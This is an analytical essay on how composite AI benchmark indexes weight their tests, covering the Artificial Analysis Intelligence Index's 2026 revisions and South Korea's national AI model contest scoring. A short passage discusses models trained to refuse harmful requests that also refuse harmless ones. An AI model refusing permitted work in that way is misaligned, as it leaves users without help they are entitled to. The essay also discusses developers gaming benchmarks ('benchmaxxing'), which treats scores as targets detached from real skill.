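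In *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models: It Don't Make No Nevermind*, Howard Wainer (1976) examined how well equal weights predict an outcome. If the predictors are standardised and uncorrelated, and their best weights are spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75, giving each a weight of 0.5 lowers the share of the outcome's variance explained by an average of about 2 percentage points per predictor. Fitted weights also fit chance patterns in the sample, so they do worse on new cases.

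In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes compared the two approaches on real decisions. The table gives the correlation between prediction and outcome. The regression weights were tested on cases not used to fit them.

| Outcome | Equal weights | Regression weights |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate students' grades, University of Illinois | 0.60 | 0.57 |
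| Later faculty ratings of graduate students, University of Oregon | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Neurosis or psychosis in psychiatric patients | 0.34 | 0.46 |

Equal weights predicted better than regression weights in both student comparisons, but clearly worse for the patients. Sample size probably explains part of the difference. The Illinois data covered 90 students and 10 predictors, while the patient data covered 861 patients and 11 predictors. An index maker with thousands of reviewed documents might well do better with regression, but one with a few dozen probably should not try it. In the earlier example of traceability and accuracy, the correlation with acceptance is 0.51 for the fitted weights and 0.46 for equal weights, even though the comparison favors the fitted weights by using the sample they were fitted to.

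Dawes's equal weights still needed expert judgement. Somebody had to choose relevant predictors, put them on a common scale and know whether a higher or lower value was better for each.

### When the dimensions conflict

These results assume that the dimensions are positively correlated, or that there is an outcome to predict. Capability tests seem to meet the first condition. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 even between tests from different categories, such as maths and coding. But it warns that tests covering many years of models will tend to correlate, since almost any test will rank a model from 2019 below one from 2025.

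An adopter chooses among current models, which may be much closer in general ability and differ mainly in their strengths. In the invented table of four models in the section on scales, for example, knowledge and coding have a correlation of 0.12 across all four models, but −0.95 without the weakest one. Even when two totals have a correlation of 0.98 across all models, the top two models can still change places.

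Capability and refusal of harmful requests may not meet the first condition. Training a model to refuse more readily may also make it refuse harmless requests, which lowers its helpfulness scores. The correlation between capability and refusal could also be positive, if more capable models are better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. An index maker has to measure the correlation among the models being compared.

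Suppose one adopter gives capability three quarters of the weight and refusal a quarter, and another does the opposite. If the two dimensions correlate at 0.73, the adopters' totals correlate at 0.92, and they could probably share a ranking. If the dimensions correlate at −0.4, the totals correlate at only 0.26. Wilks's result does not justify a shared ranking in that case, and the adopters need separate ones.

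There is also no obvious outcome to predict. User approval would be a poor choice, because a person who asks for help with a crime will disapprove of a refusal. Serious harm would be better, but it is rare and hard to trace to a particular model, so the data might contain too few cases to estimate any weight. Without an outcome, the findings of Wainer and Dawes don't apply. Choosing equal weights on z-scores then means deciding that one standard deviation of refusal is worth as much as one of capability.

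## Whose priorities published AI indexes express

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is the best-known ranking of AI models. Its maker publishes the weights, so it is unusually easy to trace the priorities people adopt when they use the index. The weights changed three times between June and October 2026.

### Three sets of weights in five months

Version 4.0 of the index, from January 2026, weighted its four categories equally, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked …*. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) shifted weight towards agentic work, in which a model uses software tools over many steps instead of answering a single question. Version 4.2 followed on 4 September and version 5 on 27 October. The table gives the category weights in per cent, and its last column gives the share of the weight on held-out tests, whose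 questions or answers are secret.

| Version | Agents (later "knowledge work") | Coding | Science | General | Held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1, June | 34 | 24 | 24 | 18 | 20 |
| 4.2, September | 30 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| 5, October | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 60 |

Version 4.3, released later in September, kept version 4.2's category weights but raised the held-out share to 45%. Artificial Analysis' lists show that the weights of individual tests changed much more than the category weights.

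| Test | What the model does | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA | Office tasks from 44 occupations | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| AA-Briefcase | Office projects lasting weeks | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| τ³-Banking | Customer support for a financial firm | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| AutomationBench-AA | Routine work across business software | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| GDP.pdf | Questions on long professional documents | 0 | 10 | 5 |
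| Terminal-Bench | Technical tasks on a command line | 16 | 10 | 10 |
| SciCode | Programming for scientific problems | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| FrontierCode | Changes to real software projects | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard academic questions | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| GPQA | Hard science questions | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| CritPt | Research-level physics | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research on a command line | 0 | 0 | 15 |
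| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | Factual questions | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | Not giving false answers | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long texts | 6 | 5 | 0 |

The category weights don't show how much of the index tests agentic work. The agentic category shrank from 34% to 30% to 25%, but Terminal-Bench, which counts as coding, is also agentic, and so are FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science. Across all categories, agentic tests had 50% of the weight in June, 40% in September and 60% in October. The October figure is 70% if CritPt counts as agentic, since models can now run code in it.

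Artificial Analysis (2026) said it chose the September weights to measure real-world use and prevent gaming. Gaming means raising a model's score on a test without making the model better at the work the test represents. The firm added two tests of office work, dropped GPQA because the best models had nearly mastered it, and doubled the held-out share.

Favoring tests of useful skills can conflict with favoring tests whose scores can be trusted. In version 4.2 of the index, the weight of CritPt, a theoretical physics test with secret answers, rose from 6% to 10%, while the weight of τ³-Banking, a customer support test, fell from 14% to 5%. Far more companies need help with customer support than with theoretical physics. If an index maker raises a test's weight because its answers are secret, the weight partly reflects trust in the score, and adopters who take it as a measure of how useful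 the skill is will be misled.

Artificial Analysis (2026) gave no reason for returning to four equally weighted categories when it announced version 5. The firm also chose to treat science as one category and office work as another, and to count AA-Briefcase three times as much as GDP.pdf within the same category.

### The September rankings

In early September, three flagship models scored within two points of each other on version 4.1.1, a minor update of the June version. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 62, one point behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026). On 3 September, OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra scored 61, below both. A day later, under version 4.2, GPT-6 Astra ranked second, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, as Jang Yu-mi (2026) reported for ZDNet Korea. The table follows three of these models, at their highest effort settings, through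 later versions.

| Model | Version 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 | 44 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 62 | 48 | 37 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61 | 53 | 57 |

GPT-6 Astra went from one point behind Muse Spark to 20 points ahead in under two months. Artificial Analysis changed the tests, the grading and the weights together, so these scores do not isolate the effect of the weights. In September, for example, it corrected answer keys, re-anchored its Elo ratings and stopped counting slow but correct code as a failure.

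A comparison of GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, gives a partial answer. Both scored 61 on the old version, and Astra led by 4 points on version 4.2. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), Astra's hallucination rate was 51% and Sol's 92%, and Astra's factual accuracy was 4 points higher. The weight on non-hallucination rose from 4% to 5%, which added 0.01 × 41 = 0.41 points to Astra's lead. The weight on accuracy rose from 8% to 10%, which added another 0.08. Astra scored about 45 Elo points below Sol on GDPval-AA, and halving that test's weight reduced Astra's lead by about 0.2 points, if the firm converted Elo ratings then as it does now.

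Those three weight changes account for about 0.7 of the 4 points. The two new tests account for about 1.1 more, because Astra scored higher than Sol on both AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf. The rest must come from the other weights, the removal of GPQA, the new grading and rounding.

The firm replaced its index at an awkward time, one day after a result that put OpenAI's new flagship model level with the old one. It said it had planned the changes for months, held them back to keep the index stable during major launches, and released some of them early because models were improving so fast. George Cameron, a co-founder, told Jang that the update wasn't a reaction to any particular event, including South Korea's national AI contest, where the team with the highest score on the index had been eliminated. That may well be true, but an outsider can't distinguish a planned improvement from a correction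 made because a result looked wrong. The firm could remove the doubt by publishing the next version's tests and weights before it scores the next big release.

### Version 5 and the open-weight gap

Between versions 4.3 and 5, the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. In version 5, that open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which had not yet released the weights (here meaning the model's internal numbers). The best model people could already download was 26 points behind.

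Most of the 12 points come from four tests. The table shows how much each test adds to the gap between Kimi and the overall leader, Claude Opus 5.5, under the published weights and under equal weights of 1/9 per test. Kimi's FrontierCode score is an upper limit, because 28 was the best score of any open-weight model.

| Test | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Gap at published weights | Gap at equal weights |
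|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 59 | 34 | 3.75 | 2.8 |
| HLE-Diamond | 68 | 37 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 46 | 28 or less | 2.7 or more | 2.0 or more |
| CritPt v2 | 61 | 45 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Total | | | 11.2 or more | 10 or more |

The gap on these tests is large with either set of weights, so the published weights are not the main reason for it. All four tests were new or revised in version 5. HLE-Diamond (a refined set of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam) and the new CritPt have the same weights as the tests they replaced, so whatever these two added to the gap came from the choice of questions.

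Kimi, however, had the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, and in Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* it still led in late November with 67.2%. The 12-point deficit should worry an adopter much less if their work resembles that test. Six models each led at least one of the nine tests in version 5, so each would rank first under some set of weights.

### How secure is first place?

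Claude Opus 5.5 leads version 5 with 58 points, and GPT-6 Astra has 57. Astra scores higher in science, with 66.6 to Opus's 59.8. Terminal-Bench-Science makes up 60% of the science score and CritPt the other 40%. Astra scored 63 on Terminal-Bench-Science and 72 on CritPt, while Opus scored 59 and 61.

Astra's lead of 6.8 in science is worth 1.7 points at a weight of 25%. Since Opus is still a point ahead overall, it must lead by (1 + 1.7) / 0.75 = 3.6 points on average in the other three categories. The weight at which the two models tie is

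3.6 / (3.6 + 6.8) ≈ 0.35

A research institute that gave science 40% of the weight would therefore probably prefer Astra. The published totals are rounded to whole points, so the science weight at which the models tie could be anywhere from 25% to 42%. Astra's 72 on CritPt also came from a lower effort setting than its other scores, which makes the estimate a little rougher.

Part of Astra's science lead depends on which physics questions count. CritPt v2 has 70 questions, but the index leaves out 30 that seven leading models solved on every attempt. Leaving out easy questions is a sensible way to tell strong models apart, but it also adds a hidden weight of the kind discussed earlier. If two models always solve those 30, leaving them out multiplies the difference between their physics scores by 70/40, or 1.75. Physics then affects the order of those models as much as the full test would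 with a weight of 17.5% instead of 10%.

### Physicians, wages and working hours

Physicians set the priorities in OpenAI's HealthBench (2025). Artificial Analysis describes the benchmark as 5,000 health conversations with physician-written grading criteria. The physicians assigned each criterion between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for things a good answer should avoid. A response's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the highest total it could have earned.

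Suppose someone asks about a parent's chest pain. A physician might give 10 points for advising an ambulance, 5 for asking about other symptoms and 3 for using plain language. A response that only advises an ambulance gets 10/18, or 56%. One that asks about other symptoms in plain language but doesn't mention an ambulance gets 8/18, or 44%. If every criterion counted equally, the second response would wrongly win by two criteria to one.

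The physicians set these values separately for each conversation, so plain language can count for more in a routine question than in an emergency, which a single fixed weight would not allow. The values still reflect what doctors think makes a good answer. Patients might give more points for reassurance, or for advice they can afford to follow.

Economic data can also supply weights. Suppose a country has 3 million customer-support workers who earn $40,000 a year and 1 million lawyers who earn $120,000. Each group earns $120 billion in total, so weights based on total wages are 0.5 each. Weights based on the number of workers are 0.75 for support and 0.25 for law. Suppose also that model A scores 80 for support and 50 for law, and model B scores 60 and 75. B wins by 67.5 to 65 with the wage weights, and A wins by 72.5 to 63.75 with the headcount weights.

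Weighting by wages is appealing because wages are real rates of exchange. But a wage is the price of an hour of work, not of a point on a test, and a 10-point gain might save a lawyer far more time than it saves a support worker. Wages also give no weight to unpaid care or to avoiding harm to people outside the company.

GDPval-AA brings economic priorities into an index less directly, through its choice of tasks. It uses OpenAI's collection of economically valuable tasks from nine major industries, but scores models with an ordinary Elo rating from blind comparisons. It had the largest weight of any test in June and left the index in October.

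Artificial Analysis uses data about jobs more directly in its indexes for six professions. It weights each ability by how often the profession's work requires it, based on a classification of work activities like O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. The table gives the weights, in per cent, from a methodology that uses the version 4.3 tests.

| Profession | Field knowledge | Agentic office work | Reasoning | Business software | Long documents | Non-hallucination | Command line |
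|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and accounting | 30 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Strategy and operations | 30 | 35 | 0 | 30 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Law | 35 | 25 | 15 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Healthcare | 30 | 25 | 10 | 10 | 15 | 10 | 0 |
| Engineering | 35 | 20 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Economics | 35 | 25 | 35 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

A 10-point lead in using business software adds 3 points to a model's score on the strategy and operations index, half a point on the legal index and nothing on the economics index. These differences are much larger than any between versions of the main index. For a law firm, the legal index is probably a better guide than the main one.

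Frequency is a poor measure of importance when mistakes are rare but serious. A lawyer may spend little time checking whether a cited case exists, yet one invented case in a court filing can do more damage than many clumsy paragraphs. The points physicians assign in HealthBench can reflect how serious an error is, unlike a count of working hours. Artificial Analysis seems to partly allow for this, since it weights non-hallucination most heavily in law and healthcare. By November, it also listed non-hallucination among the abilities in its strategy and operations index, where non-hallucination had previously had no weight.

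### Adopters who set their own weights

Even with a separate index for each profession, the index maker still chooses the weights. Dynaboard (2021) and the tool by Jung and colleagues (2026) let users choose them instead. Adopters can also apply their own weights in a spreadsheet if the index maker publishes the score on every test.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky objected that leaderboards leave out what a model's predictions cost. Artificial Analysis still gives cost no weight in its Intelligence Index and reports it separately. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58 and costs $10.04 for an average task in the index, while GPT-6.1 Sol scores 55 and costs $1.27. The extra 3 points cost $8.77 a task, or about $2.92 each. A bank that checks a few large contracts might pay that, but a shop that answers thousands of routine emails would not.

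The effort setting matters as much as the choice of model. Opus 5.5 tops the ranking with a score of 58, but an adopter who runs it at low effort gets a model that scores only 35 and costs $0.98 a task. Sol at its highest effort costs only 29 cents more per task than Opus 5.5 at low effort and scores 20 points higher.

Safety also has no category of its own in the Intelligence Index. The nearest thing is a rule in AutomationBench-AA, a test with a weight of 5%, that gives a model zero for a task if it breaks any of the task's restrictions. On 1 December, Artificial Analysis introduced a separate Safety Index, which measures how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It combines four public tests with one of the firm's own, which checks whether refusals hold up when someone tries to get around them.

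With two separate indexes, adopters have to decide how much safety counts. Suppose one model leads another by 1 point on intelligence but trails it by 10 points on safety. The safer model wins if safety gets more than 1/11 of the weight, or about 9%. Near the top of the ranking, then, even a mild preference for safety could decide the choice. If the safer model were 20 points behind on intelligence, safety would need more than two thirds of the weight, which only an adopter who put safety first would give it.

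### Training for the index

Published weights also affect what model developers do. A developer who wants a higher rank gains most by working on tests where the weight is large relative to the effort of gaining a point. In version 5, a point on FrontierCode counts three times as much as a point on GDP.pdf. GPT-6 Astra could make up its one-point deficit with about 7 more points on FrontierCode, but would need 20 on GDP.pdf.

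The standard version of Muse Spark 1.3 scored 47 on τ³-Banking, 12 points higher than its predecessor. At a weight of 14%, that gain contributed 1.7 points of the 4-point rise in its total score. Two days after the model's release, version 4.2 of the index cut the weight to 5%, so the same gain would then have contributed only 0.6 points. There is no evidence that Meta chose its training with the weights in mind, and customer support is a useful skill. But a developer who did plan around the weights would have wasted a good deal of effort.

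This incentive can be useful. If the tests measure real work well, developers who train for a high score also make their models more useful, and weights that match adopters' needs direct that effort tothe skills adopters need most. The incentive becomes harmful when a score is easier to raise than the skill it is supposed to measure. Jang reports that companies such as AfterQuery, in the United States, now sell data and training methods for improving results on particular benchmarks, a practice Koreans call "benchmaxxing".

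In a separate 2026 paper, Gordienko and colleagues use ideas from the mathematics of voting to study how well benchmark rankings hold up when developers train for particular benchmarks. If each test is a voter, a developer who trains for it is trying to win over that voter, and a weighted average gives some voters many more votes than others.

Cameron told Jang that the index is protected by combining ten different tests, keeping some of them secret and adding new ones. No test has a weight above 15%, so 10 undeserved points on one test add at most 1.5 points to the total. That is still enough to change the order at the top of version 5, where the first three models score 58, 57 and 55.

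Secrecy is the stronger protection because a developer can't train on questions or answers it has never seen. The held-out share of the index has risen from about 20% to 60%. (The June weights of AA-Omniscience and CritPt, the two held-out tests at the time, add up to 18%.) Developers can still train on similar tasks, since the firm publishes what each test covers and how much it counts. The policy also has exceptions, such as Terminal-Bench-Science, which is public but joined the index with a weight of 15%, as high as any test's in version 5.

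This protection also means that adopters can't inspect a secret test to see whether it resembles their own work, so they have to trust whoever wrote it. AA-Briefcase is the index maker's own test, and FrontierCode belongs to Cognition, a company that sells an AI coding agent. Together they make up 30% of the index's weight. Both tests may be excellent, but their owners' views of good office work and good code now affect every model's ranking, and few outsiders can question those views.

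### The case for one standard

Cameron's main defence of the index is that it treats every model alike. He told Jang that the firm listens to AI companies and users but doesn't change the method to suit a particular company, model or country. Without a common standard, every developer could advertise weights that put its own model first. This would be easy in version 5, where six models each lead at least one test.

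This is a good argument against letting developers choose the weights, and for having a default ranking. It is a weaker argument against letting adopters choose, because comparison depends on giving all the models the same tests under the same conditions. Two adopters with different weights can both use the same published scores, and if they prefer different models, each can explain exactly why.

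The standard has also not been very stable. Claude Opus 5 scored 63 in August, but Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* lists a version 5 score of 44 for the same model. Cameron considers such changes natural because an index has to keep up with what AI can do, and an index made of tests that every model passes would indeed be useless. But scores can then be compared only within one version, and a buyer who sees a 63 in an old article and a 58 in a new one could easily pick the weaker model.

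Raschka, who lists the scores in a gallery of model designs, records the version and date with every score and keeps the old and new totals separate. In early November, only 15 of the gallery's 110 models had a total under version 5, so most couldn't yet be compared with the new leaders. Artificial Analysis now also publishes a Progress Index, which uses the same kind of statistical model as the Epoch Capabilities Index to put models released years apart on one scale. Artificial Analysis can then keep changing the Intelligence Index's tests and weights without also having to use it as a record of progress.

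## A worked case: South Korea's 2026 contest for a national AI model

In August 2026, South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT eliminated the team with the best Artificial Analysis score from its national AI contest. Motif Technologies scored 47.4 on the index, against 37.4 for Upstage, 35.0 for SK Telecom and 31.0 for LG AI Research, but came last of the four overall. The ministry later published all the scores behind the ranking, so anyone can calculate which other weights or scales would have changed it.

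### Five dimensions and 100 points

The contest is officially called the Independent AI Foundation Model project, or Dokpamo for short in Korean. The original plan, as vice minister Ryu Je-myeong describes it in Kim (2026), *Reason for AAII No. 1 Motif's Elimination*, was to choose two winners after a third round and have them spend 2027 building models with about 95% of "global-level capabilities". Each team that survived the second round gets about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips, according to Han and Kim (2026), *Second Round of Dokpamo*. Leasing them costs about 40 billion won per team.

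The ministry was an adopter of the Artificial Analysis index and also an index maker, because it built its own composite score around it. It divided 100 points among five dimensions, so 25 points is a weight of 0.25:

- The Artificial Analysis index had 25 points.
- A benchmark from the National Information Society Agency, a government body, had 15. It covers eight areas, including maths, Korean and safety.
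- Ten outside experts had 35. They read the teams' documents and questioned them over about five days, with 10 points for technology and strategy, 10 for achievements and plans, and 15 for the expected benefit to the wider economy and AI industry.
- Forty-nine heads of AI start-ups had 15. They tried each model on a website that its team provided and rated it from 1 to 5.
- The public had 10. The ministry drew 200 people at random, within quotas for age and gender, and 185 of them rated the models on the same scale.

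The 20 scores in the table are the ministry's published figures, as Kim (2026) reported them in *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round*.

| Team | Index (25) | National benchmark (15) | Experts (35) | Start-up heads (15) | Public (10) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 8.8 | 13.4 | 29.3 | 11.6 | 7.5 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 9.4 | 13.3 | 29.1 | 10.8 | 7.3 | 69.9 |
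| LG AI Research | 7.8 | 12.8 | 29.5 | 11.3 | 7.6 | 69.0 |
| Motif | 11.9 | 12.7 | 27.1 | 8.4 | 5.7 | 65.8 |

Customer support for a financial firm made up 14% of the index, so it was worth 3.5 of the contest's 100 points. Korean was one of eight areas in a 15-point benchmark, so it was worth about 2 points if the areas counted equally. That is an odd balance for a national model, although the user panels may have partly offset it.

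The index was worth 25 points, and the two user panels together were worth another 25. But a one-step rise in every user rating, such as from 3 to 4, adds 5 points to a team's total, while a team has to raise its index score by 20 to gain the same amount. That is more than the gap between Motif's and LG's index scores.

### Where Motif lost

Only one team would be eliminated, so Motif needed to beat third-placed LG to stay in. The next table shows Motif's lead or deficit against LG on each dimension, and each dimension's effective influence, meaning its share of the differences between the four totals. Both columns, like the other recalculations in this section, are calculated from the published scores and are not the ministry's own figures.

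| Dimension | Weight | Motif minus LG, in points | Effective influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index | 0.25 | +4.1 | −0.66 |
| National benchmark | 0.15 | −0.1 | 0.14 |
| Experts | 0.35 | −2.4 | 0.48 |
| Start-up heads | 0.15 | −2.9 | 0.65 |
| Public | 0.10 | −1.9 | 0.39 |
| Total | 1.00 | −3.2 | 1.00 |

The index's influence is negative only because Motif, the team that did best on it, had the lowest total. A high index score didn't lower any team's total. Among the other three teams, the index has an influence of 0.68, more than any other dimension.

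The start-up heads had less than half the experts' weight but more influence, because their scores varied more from model to model. The experts' scores ran from 27.1 to 29.5 out of 35, a range of 7% of the available points. The start-up heads' scores ran from 8.4 to 11.6 out of 15, a range of 21%.

The national benchmark reduced Motif's lead over LG by only 0.1 points. Before the full scores came out, Park (2026), in *Three-Way Race for the Top Spot*, suspected that it had erased most of Motif's lead. This was reasonable, since at that point the ministry had released only the average for each group of scores and the gap between first and fourth place.

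Ryu said that no single criterion was decisive and that the public's ratings had not affected the selection. The scores support both statements. Without the public's 10 points, Motif is still last, with 60.1 to LG's 61.4. It is also last without the start-up heads (57.4 to 57.7), without the experts (38.7 to 39.5) and without the national benchmark (53.1 to 56.2).

The two user panels together decided who was eliminated, although neither did so alone. Without either panel's scores, Upstage would have 51.8 points out of 75, Motif 51.7, SK Telecom 51.5 and LG 50.1, so LG would have been eliminated. The first three are too close to rank using rounded scores, but LG is clearly last.

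### How much weight Motif needed

Equal weights would not have helped Motif. With a weight of 0.20 on each dimension, the unweighted averages are 72.1 for SK Telecom, 70.8 for Upstage, 70.4 for LG and 64.5 for Motif. The order is the same, but Motif's deficit to LG grows from 3.2 points to 5.9 because equal weighting reduces the weight of the index, where Motif was strongest, and doubles the weight of the public, who liked it least.

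Many critics thought the ministry had given model performance too little weight. Kim (2026), in *National AI Team Fails at 'Point Allocation Design'*, objects that 60 of the 100 points depended heavily on qualitative judgement, and asks whether the project is meant to find the company that can build a world-class model or the AI that is most useful now. The scores show how much the ministry would have had to change the weights to change the result.

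Suppose the two benchmarks gain weight together, while the experts and users keep their ratio of 35 to 25. Motif leads LG by 10 points out of 100 on the benchmarks and trails by 12 on the expert and user scores, so the two tie when the benchmarks have 12/22 of the weight, or about 55%. The benchmarks would need about 68% of the weight for Motif to come first. With an even split between benchmarks and human judgement, Motif would still have been last by a point.

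Raising the weight of the index alone lifts Motif with a smaller change in weight, because Motif gained nothing from the national benchmark. If the other four dimensions keep the same relative weights, Motif passes LG when the index has about 37% of the total weight and takes first place at about 47%. Anyone who says the allocation wrongly eliminated Motif therefore has to defend either a weight of at least 37% for the index or a cut specifically to the weight of the user panels.

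One argument for such a weight is that, if the goal is 95% of the world's best, the index measures it most directly of the five. Claude Opus 5 scored 63 on the same version, so Motif reached about 75% of that level, Upstage 59%, SK Telecom 56% and LG 49%. But the ministry had also set out to reward practical use. Its AI director, Kim Kyung-man, said in Money Today's *"Why are we falling behind"?* (2026) that the first round had focused on original models and the second on applying them, because AI agents were becoming more important.

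### Did the conversion shrink Motif's lead?

Motif complained that its 16-point lead over LG on the index had shrunk to about 4 points in the total, which it said made the quantitative tests less able to separate the teams. Lee Seung-hyun (2026) reports this in *모티프의 독파모 평가 이의 제기는 타당한가*, a column on whether the objection was justified.

The ministry converted the index scores by multiplying them by 0.25, which cut the gaps between them to a quarter of their size. The other gaps shrank even more because their weights were smaller. SK Telecom's lead over Motif in the start-up heads' scores, for example, fell from 21 points out of 100 to 3.2. After conversion, the index still had the widest gap between first and last of any dimension, at 4.1 points, so in this sense the complaint fails.

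Motif's argument about the scale is better. A team needed an index score of 100 to earn all 25 points, and no model was close to that. Claude Opus 5 would have earned 15.75. But on the national benchmark, all four teams earned at least 12.7 of the 15 points. The ministry could reasonably have given full marks for a lower index score, and the next table shows what would have happened under several such rules.

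| How the scores are converted | SK Telecom | Upstage | LG | Motif | Eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published: index score of 100 earns 25 points | 70.6 | 69.9 | 69.0 | 65.8 | Motif |
| Index score of 63 earns 25 points | 75.7 | 75.3 | 73.5 | 72.7 | Motif |
| Best of the four earns 25, others in proportion | 80.3 | 80.2 | 77.6 | 78.9 | LG |
| Index stretched so that the worst earns 0 and the best 25 | 67.9 | 70.3 | 61.2 | 78.9 | LG |
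| All five dimensions stretched in this way | 78.0 | 71.5 | 60.7 | 25.0 | Motif |

Motif would have survived if the index score needed for full marks had been set at about 56 or lower. Setting it at 63, the score of one of the world's strongest models, would have been a natural choice for a project that aims at the global level, and would have left Motif last by 0.8 points. Giving full marks to the best of the four would have saved Motif, but a team's points would then have depended on who else entered.

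Stretching only the index puts Motif far ahead, because it makes each index point worth about six times as much and leaves the other scores unchanged. Stretching all five dimensions leaves Motif with only its 25 index points, because it was last on the other four. This second rule is a poor one for a contest with four teams, because it turns a difference of 0.7 points on the national benchmark into 15.

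Lee, an adjunct professor at Gachon University, defends the conversion as a way to correct for the index's uncertainty. The column cites Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School, who finds the index useful for rough comparisons but says it's unclear what a given difference in score means. Lee concludes that carrying such differences directly into the points would be a statistical error.

But the ministry did convert them directly into points. Multiplying by 0.25 shrinks real and chance differences equally, so Motif's lead is no more or less certain after conversion. To correct for uncertainty, the ministry would have had to treat small gaps differently from large ones, or use a range of scores. Lee's argument does support giving a modest weight to a measure that nobody can fully interpret, and the column suggests 20% to 30% for an outside index. Motif comes last at every weight in that range.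 But the same argument applies to the experts, whose scores counted for 35 points. Lee accepts that ten people are a small sample and that their judgements would be hard to reproduce.

The conversion of the national benchmark scores is also unexplained. Upstage had the highest raw score, 732.4 to SK Telecom's 728.7, but SK Telecom got 13.4 points and Upstage 13.3. Simply rescaling the raw totals would not have put SK Telecom ahead, so the ministry must have combined the eight areas in some other way. Perhaps it weighted them unequally, in which case the weights reversed the two teams' order. The reversal did not affect the final order, because SK Telecom beat Upstage by 0.7 points overall.

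Rivals also questioned whether Motif had earned its index score. AfterQuery, the American data company, called itself the "sole data partner" for Motif's model and advertised the model's results on several tests, as Seo (2026) reported in *'독파모 탈락' 모티프 대표 '벤치맥싱 아니다' 항변*. Two of those tests, τ³-Banking and Terminal-Bench, made up 30% of the index and so 7.5 points of the contest. Motif's chief executive replied that the data was meant to improve the model's work as an agent, and that higher scores followed from that. Artificial Analysis told the ministry that it had found no evidence of systematic memorisation or overfitting, and the ministry let the score stand in full, so doubts about the score can't explain why Motif lost.

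### Ten experts and 234 users

A panel of ten experts awarded 35 points, more than any other dimension carried. The ministry dropped the panel's highest and lowest marks and averaged the rest, so each remaining mark had a weight of 35/8, or about 4.4 points. Each start-up head had about 0.31 points and each member of the public about 0.05, so an expert whose mark counted had roughly 80 times the weight of a member of the public.

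That is a good reason to want to know how the experts reached their marks. For *이의 제기에 공개된 독파모 점수…참여 업체들 "이젠 모티프가 답할 차례"*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) spoke to people at companies in the contest. One welcomed the release of the scores but complained that nobody could tell how the ministry had picked the experts or what they had based their marks on. Another opposed naming the experts, because Korea has few qualified people and a named judge could not serve again.

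Even if the experts had given Motif the same mark as LG, however, Motif would still have been 0.8 points behind, so the experts did not decide the result by themselves. Motif needed 30.3 from them to tie, more than any team received. The objection to the panel is a sound criticism of the contest's design, but it gives Motif little ground for claiming the place.

Motif's doubts about the user ratings matter more. It argued that people who know which company made a model may prefer a famous name, and asked whether the raters had known. Motif's average rating was 2.80 from the start-up heads and 2.85 from the public, while every other team averaged more than 3.5 from both. If both of Motif's averages had been 0.64 higher, it would have tied with LG overall while still having the lowest user ratings of the four teams.

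Name recognition would therefore have to explain about two thirds of the gap between Motif and LG in the users' scores, which seems a lot. Upstage is a start-up too, and its combined score from the users was only 0.8 points below LG's. The heads of AI start-ups, who presumably care less about famous names than the public does, rated Motif just as low. But Upstage may be much better known than Motif. The scores can't separate the effect of a name from the quality of a model, though a test with the names hidden could.

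The websites are another possible cause. The ministry told the raters to judge the content of the answers and ignore the design, according to Kim (2026), in *Ministry of Science and ICT Reveals Reasons for Motif's Rejection*. But each team supplied its own site, and a slow or awkward one could easily lower a rating anyway. A company of about 30 people has fewer staff to spare for a website than SK Telecom does. Separate sites were a fair test if the ministry wanted to know which team could deliver a usable service, but if it wanted to compare the models, it could have put all four behind the same interface.

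### What the teams had agreed to

The ministry's main defence was that the teams had accepted the rules. In *Ministry of Science and ICT Addresses 'Fairness' of Dokpamo Evaluation* (2026), it told Kim that it had set the criteria after repeatedly consulting all four teams, and that none had objected to the final plan before the evaluation. Rivals interviewed by Jang and colleagues gave a similar account and said that Motif must have known the criteria.

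The scores can't show who agreed to what, but they are consistent with the ministry having followed its plan as announced. The index scores and user ratings both convert to points in simple proportion. For example, the start-up heads' ratings of Motif totalled 137 out of a possible 245, and 137/245 of 15 points is 8.4. These figures show no sign of an adjustment aimed at one team.

Agreeing on the weights in advance is valuable because nobody yet knows whom they will favour, but it doesn't make them right. Han and Kim ask whether the ministry had explained the conversion formula clearly enough to the companies, and a team could easily accept "25 points for the index" without noticing that about 9 of those points were unattainable. The teams were also negotiating in their own interest. The people who will pay for the national models and use them had no part in setting the weights, although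 some of them later helped with the scoring.

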